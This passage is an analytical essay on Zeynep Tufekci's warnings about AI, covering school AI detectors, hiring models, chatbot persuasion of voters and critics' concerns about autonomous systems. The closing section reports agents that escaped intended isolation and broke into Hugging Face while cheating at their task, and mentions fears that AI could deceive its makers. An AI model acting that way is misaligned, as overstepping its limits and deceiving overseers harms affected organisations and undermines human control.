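Tufekci also warned that schools would treat AI essays as a problem of catching plagiarists. Many students had taken tests monitored by automated eye-tracking systems during the pandemic, and she expected more surveillance, a "fruitless arms race" against chatbots, and some false accusations.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), a Stanford study that appeared four months later, suggested she was right. The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61 percent of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. The detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because AI text tends to use predictable words, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. Turnitin,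 which sells detection software to schools, replied that it had found a significant gap only in texts of under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

The best commercial detectors now wrongly flag far fewer people. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detector GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none from before ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that a competitor, Pangram, wrongly flagged one human-written abstract in 5,000. Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by human writers. GPTZero and Pangram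 flagged none of them, while a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 19.

A school that collects 10,000 honest essays a year would wrongly accuse two students at Pangram's rate and nearly 400 at Originality.ai's. These figures are rough because published abstracts and passages by well-known authors differ from schoolwork. Free tools can be much worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Depending on the detector, the share of manuscripts wrongly flagged ranged from none to all.

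Even the best detectors have two problems. First, they often flag prose that students have only tidied up with AI, which many schools allow. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of lightly edited abstracts, and GPTZero 38 to 49 percent. A student who wrote an essay and had a chatbot fix the grammar could therefore be accused of having written none of it. Second, students who do cheat can evade detection. More than 96 percent of AI rewrites escaped both detectors after "humanization", which disguises AI text as human writing, and how often Pangram misses AI text depends heavily on which model wrote it. These results support Tufekci's description of an arms race, and the detectors are not clearly winning it.

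*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* recommends looking at evidence of how a student produced the work instead of relying on a detector's score. This is sensible, but logging every draft and keystroke would bring back the surveillance that worried Tufekci. Judging essays without software is also risky. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to guess which essays were AI-written, GPTZero classified as AI only about two thirds of the essays they suspected. A teacher acting on suspicion alone may well accuse more innocent students than a good detector would.

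### What schools do now

Schools have not settled on one approach. *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026) found that most American states have published guidance on AI for schools, but few include concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating. That leaves the decision to individual teachers. The 74's *The end of homework?* (2026) reports that teachers across the country are rethinking homework or giving it up. The version republished by KRDO opens with Al Rabanera, a teacher who tells each new class he knows they are using AI. *4 Steps To Prevent AI Writing Schools and Universities Should Take* (Ofgang, October 2026) was still urging schools and universities to do more against AI-written essays.

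Teachers who stop assigning homework but still want essays have to find class time for the writing, which is half of Tufekci's proposal. In the other half, students research with AI at home and examine its output together, which requires the staff she asked for. Without that staff, in-class writing is closer to Smith's blue book than to what Tufekci proposed.

### People whose skills lose their value

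Her third warning was about workers. At the end of the full column, she demanded a stronger safety net for them and wrote that people deserve to be valued as people, "not just as bundles of skills". Smith quotes parts of this ending that the syndicated text omits. Tufekci wanted some of the new wealth to go into "expanding free time and better working conditions for more people", and society to educate people equitably for the more complex skills that would become essential.

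A reader of Front Porch Republic commented that this sounded like an old promise used to justify job losses, and that workers over 40 are much less likely to qualify for the new jobs. The criticism is a little unfair, because Tufekci asked for policies so that people's dignity would not depend on retraining. But the reader did identify a weak point in the hope that education will equip people for more complex work.

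Research that Contractor and Reyes cite suggests that using AI at work does not reliably teach people new skills. Senior patent lawyers did better on their own after working with an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. Software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. If juniors learn less on the job, more people will need the safety net.

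Tufekci's precedent, the reforms that followed mechanisation, also offers limited comfort because those reforms came slowly. The United States had mechanised textile mills for more than a century before Congress set a national minimum wage in 1938, so most of the workers displaced by the first machines had died by then.

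## Cheap use at scale and the lessons of social media

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tufekci had been writing in the Times about online data and politics for ten years and had seen governments act late. Most of what she said about AI in 2023 grew out of that earlier writing.

### A decade of warnings about platforms

In November 2012, ten days after Barack Obama's re-election, Tufekci published the column "Beware the Smart Campaign". Obama's team had used an unprecedented number of data analysts and social scientists to decide which voters to approach and how. According to the extracts in Hot Air's *Beware the smart campaign* (2012), she feared that such methods would make campaigns better at manipulating people. As early as 2007, for example, the campaign had run a randomised experiment to find the best combination of family picture, message and button placement. She did not accuse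 the campaign of misleading anyone. In a passage she posted on the blog of CITP, a Princeton technology policy centre (*My NYT Op-Ed*), she asked what data campaigns held and what rights voters had over it.

A reader of that post, Benjamin Mako Hill, replied that negative advertising and photo opportunities were no less scary, and that he wasn't convinced the new methods worked much better. This was a good objection, and for years there was little evidence to settle it.

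Tufekci's 2017 TED talk, *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, describes the mechanism more fully. Supermarkets put sweets at children's eye level beside the till, an arrangement she called a "persuasion architecture". It is the same for every shopper and limited by the space at the till. A website can build a different one for each user from data on that person's weaknesses, and show it on a private screen where nobody else will notice. She imagined a system that learns from past sales who is likely to buy a ticket to Las Vegas. It might find that people with bipolar disorder are easy to sell to just before a manic phase, without the airline or the programmers knowing it had found this pattern.

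Her best figures came from an experiment that Facebook ran on 61 million Americans in 2010. Some users saw an election-day message with small pictures of friends who had clicked "I voted". Showing it once brought out another 340,000 voters, or about one for every 180 people in the experiment. Tufekci compared this with the roughly 100,000 votes that decided the 2016 presidential election. The comparison is loose, because the extra voters were spread across the country while the decisive votes were in a few states. But it explains her interest in scale, since an effect too small to notice in one person can be larger than the margin in an election.

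She also said that Facebook was either a giant con whose advertisements did not work or a company with alarming influence. A third possibility fits her own argument better. Advertisements that sway very few people can still earn a fortune if billions see them.

In early November 2022, about four weeks before ChatGPT appeared, some critics of Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, hoped that advertisers would force him to moderate it. In *We Pay an Ugly Cost for Ads on Twitter*, Tufekci called this wishful thinking. Advertisers pay for attention and data, which leads platforms to promote divisive posts that keep people looking and to build models that predict their vulnerabilities. The same models could help someone track down women who might seek abortions. To make money this way, a platform needs hundreds of millions of users, including many in countries where it has hardly any staff. Facebook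 had few employees who spoke Burmese when people in Myanmar were using it to spread ethnic hatred. Tufekci wanted regulation, other business models, industry self-regulation and action by citizens, but gave few details.

### A billion users and the bar exam

Tufekci applied this reasoning to AI in an interview with Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who presents the GZERO World podcast. Bremmer recorded the interview at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023, almost a year after her ChatGPT column, and GZERO Media (2023) released it on 23 December. In it, Tufekci mentions the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October.

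In the transcript of GZERO Media's *Talking AI*, Bremmer asked Tufekci what worried her about the way people discussed AI. She said there was too much talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds humans across nearly all mental tasks. Calculators already beat people at some things without changing society much. She thought it mattered more whether AI let companies and governments do things on a large scale that had been too difficult or expensive before. An agency can use a system to decide who gets benefits even if the system can't pass the bar exam. She wanted people to ask "what happens if it's used by a billion people".

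Her main example was hiring. Managers tend to hire people like themselves and people from their own alumni networks, and Tufekci agreed that it might be easier to correct a biased model than a biased manager. But a company could correct its model for race and gender, then use it to find applicants who resemble its most productive staff. The model might reject everyone prone to chronic depression, based on patterns in their online posts that no interviewer could see. The company would have a more diverse workforce without knowing that it had screened out these applicants.

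An employer could also use such a model deliberately, to find likely whistle-blowers or union organisers. Tufekci said the model would not need to be perfect, or better than a person. Few employers would spend $10,000 investigating each applicant, but if software is right 80 percent of the time and costs 10 cents, "they're going to use it".

Mediocre accuracy would not deter an employer from using such software. Imagined here is a company with 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 would try to organise a union, and software that is right about 80 percent of the people in each group. Investigating everyone would cost $100 million, while the software costs $1,000. It flags 400 of the organisers and 1,900 of the other 9,500 applicants, so more than four fifths of the people it flags are not organisers. The company can reject everyone flagged and still have 7,700 applicants. Only 100 of these are organisers,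 so their share has fallen from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. The software's errors mostly harm the 1,900 people rejected by mistake, who never learn why they were rejected.

Tufekci's price and accuracy figures were illustrative, and she did not name an employer that had done this. The software she described, which sorts people, is also older than generative AI. But LLMs probably make the problem worse, because an employer no longer has to build a special model and can instead give an applicant's posts to a chatbot and ask about the applicant.

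American law already forbids employers to reject people for supporting a union, but it is hard to find out when they do. An auditor can check whether a hiring model treats men and women equally because companies usually know applicants' sex. But nobody has a list of the applicants who are prone to depression, so an auditor has nothing to check the model's choices against.

### Banning uses and revising rules

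Tufekci did not think governments could keep AI scarce, as they try to keep enriched uranium, because the methods were old and fairly simple and the data was now plentiful. But she thought they could forbid some uses. She wanted to ban facial recognition on phones, which would let a stalker learn a stranger's name by pointing a camera at them. Regulators already keep heavy metals out of food, even when allowing them would make a product cheaper.

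The food comparison works well for products sold to the public. An official can download a phone app and see what it does, much as an inspector can buy a tin of fish and test it. The comparison works less well for hiring software, which runs inside a company and leaves applicants with nothing they can have tested.

A ban would not stop a determined stalker from running facial recognition on a laptop either. But by Tufekci's own reasoning, if the harm comes mainly from a billion people having the tool on their phones, a ban that leaves it to a few thousand offenders would still prevent most of that harm.

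Tufekci took her lesson about timing from Jacinda Ardern, the former prime minister of New Zealand. After a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook, Ardern launched the Christchurch Call to get governments and technology companies to act against such material. She told Tufekci that guardrails are hard to add afterwards, because companies create "facts on the ground" and make money from them, and governments then become reluctant to interfere.

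When Bremmer asked which regulation gave her most hope, Tufekci would not pick one. She was encouraged that so many governments were trying something and expected to revise it, as companies do with their products. This is sensible when nobody can predict what a technology will do, but it fits poorly with Ardern's lesson. If the first rule is weak, companies will build their businesses around it and will have those businesses to defend when a government tries to revise it.

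Tufekci's later remarks about regulation differ. In February 2025, she thought it was wrong to try to restrict or control generative AI, since anyone with the code and the model's files could copy it, according to *Zeynep Tüfekçi reminds us to look past the benchmarks* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In London in June 2026, she urged governments to require guardrails. Fulbright UK's *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares about AI?* (2026) reports that she accused companies of "digital pollution" that nobody made them clean up. She also criticised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, for treating a public problem as a matter of individual consent.

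These positions are compatible if she meant in 2025 that governments can't control who has the models, which is what she had told Bremmer. But the student reporter paraphrased her more broadly, as saying that government regulation is unlikely to work in the long run. Either she went further at MIT than she did before or since, or the reporter left out a qualification.

### Artificial good-enough intelligence

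Tufekci named the argument about scale in the title of her MIT lecture, "What if the Real Threat is Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence?" By "artificial good-enough intelligence" she meant AI that changes society because it is cheap, fast and adequate, without being better than people. She said cars replaced horses because they were much easier to get, not because they were faster.

She also argued that some institutions work only because a task is difficult, a point hardly present in the Bremmer interview. A good cover letter used to take an evening, so an applicant could write only a few, and an employer could take a careful letter as a sign of real interest. An LLM can write hundreds in the same evening. Employers then receive piles of polished letters from which they learn nothing, and use AI to screen them.

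The computer scientist Jessica Hullman heard Tufekci develop this argument in December 2025, in a keynote at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. According to Hullman, whom Ingram quotes in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, employers who can no longer learn anything from letters may rely on the prestige of an applicant's university or on personal connections. Tufekci had hoped in 2023 that automated hiring might weaken these same alumni networks.

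In her abstract for the NeurIPS keynote *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she extended the point to proof of accuracy, authenticity, sincerity "and even humanity". In London, she gave the example of courts, which may malfunction if AI lets people file far more documents than before, much as ChatGPT's answers threatened to overwhelm the volunteers at Stack Overflow.

She worries as much about what will replace the lost signals as about the loss itself. In a talk to radiologists the same month, she mentioned classrooms that make students write essays on camera. If nobody can trust a video or a testimonial, she said, a society might turn to central surveillance. Klenske (2025), in *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI*, quotes her describing her nightmare as "less Terminator and more Big Brother". By the London lecture she was imagining iris scans to prove that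 someone is human, which would leave a few technology companies holding the biometric records of billions of people.

Tufekci relies heavily on history here, and she overstates one comparison. She wrote in the abstract that printing led to religious wars that killed proportionally more people than all other major wars and pandemics since. The Thirty Years' War, the deadliest of them, began in 1618, more than 160 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, and princes had many other reasons to fight. Printing helped the Reformation spread, but it can't be blamed for most of those deaths. The cover letter is better evidence, because each step from letters becoming easier to write to their becoming useless as a signal is easy to follow.

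### Can chatbots change votes?

Two large sets of experiments, both published in December 2025, bear on the fear that Tufekci expressed in 2012. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report the first in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*). They had people chat with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. A fourth experiment was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. After three to five rounds of conversation, people moved towards the model's side by more than researchers usually find with political advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

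In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 people and 707 political issues to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. Size mattered less. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the gain at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. This fits the idea of good-enough intelligence, because a campaign that trains and instructs a modest model well may not need the most powerful one.

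But the same results count against Tufekci's account of how the persuasion would work. She had feared messages that exploited each person's weaknesses, and appeals to emotion such as the Obama family photographs. Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring the message to the individual mattered less than training and instructions. As Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* explains, the most persuasive chatbots simply gave the most information. (The researchers probably knew much less about each participant than Facebook knows about its users, so they may have underestimated what tailoring can do.)

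The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is much closer to Tufekci's 2022 worry about ChatGPT than to her worry about Facebook, because a voter who hears twenty specific claims about tax policy in five minutes cannot check them.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real campaign. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and they had agreed to talk to it. Most voters do not seek out the other side's chatbot. The larger risk may be that the owner of a chatbot people already use every day for other things makes it favor one side. Tufekci raised a similar concern in 2017, when she asked how anyone would know if Facebook mobilized only one candidate's supporters.

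Faked pictures, voices and videos had caused more alarm before the 2024 elections, but they seem to have mattered less than many people feared. Meta said in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around the year's major elections. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but this is still far from the flood of fakes that had been predicted. Tufekci had not predicted in the Bremmer interview that fakes would decide elections, and her later concern, that people will stop believing genuine evidence, is much harder to measure.

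### Systems that act on their own

Tufekci's argument depends on someone using the machine, such as an employer screening applicants, a campaign targeting voters or a stalker pointing a phone. Many AI researchers worry about highly capable systems doing damage nobody asked for, and they object that she distracts from this risk by playing down AGI. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, said at the same NeurIPS conference that AI systems might deceive their makers. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* reports that Bengio expected catastrophic harms in "three to 10 or 20 years".

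The objection became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 700 agents coordinated, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), denied that the system had run amok. He said it was doing what it had been asked to do and had cheated. His description of the motive is fair, but it does little to support Tufekci's argument. No powerful person wanted the break-in, so an account of who uses AI against whom would not have predicted it.

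Tufekci does not appear to have replied to this case, though she had answered the general objection several times. In 2017 she called the Terminator "a distant threat", and she told Bremmer that existential risk was a separate question from the one she was asking. At NeurIPS, when an audience member said that researchers already knew about the problems she described, she replied that she kept hearing about "mass unemployment versus human extinction" instead. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a fuller version of her position in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject treating it as a separate species.

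Her replies are mostly about what people pay attention to. People may well talk too much about extinction and too little about cover letters, but that is not evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Her historical examples do not settle that question either, because they show that people usually misjudge a new technology early on. This is as much a reason to doubt her forecast as Bengio's, and she told the radiologists that her own predictions had been no exception.

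In London, a few weeks before the break-in, Tufekci said that companies were selling "a human on a chip" when AI is "a useful toaster". A toaster is a poor comparison for software that can plan and carry out an attack on another company. She came closer to the objectors in her column of 30 June, in a passage that Simanaitis quotes: "We can't fully control generative models." She wrote that developers can never be sure their attempts to steer a model will work as intended. She was writing about chatbots that give customers the wrong answer, but the same lack of control worries Bengio, and it becomes more dangerous as the systems become more capable.
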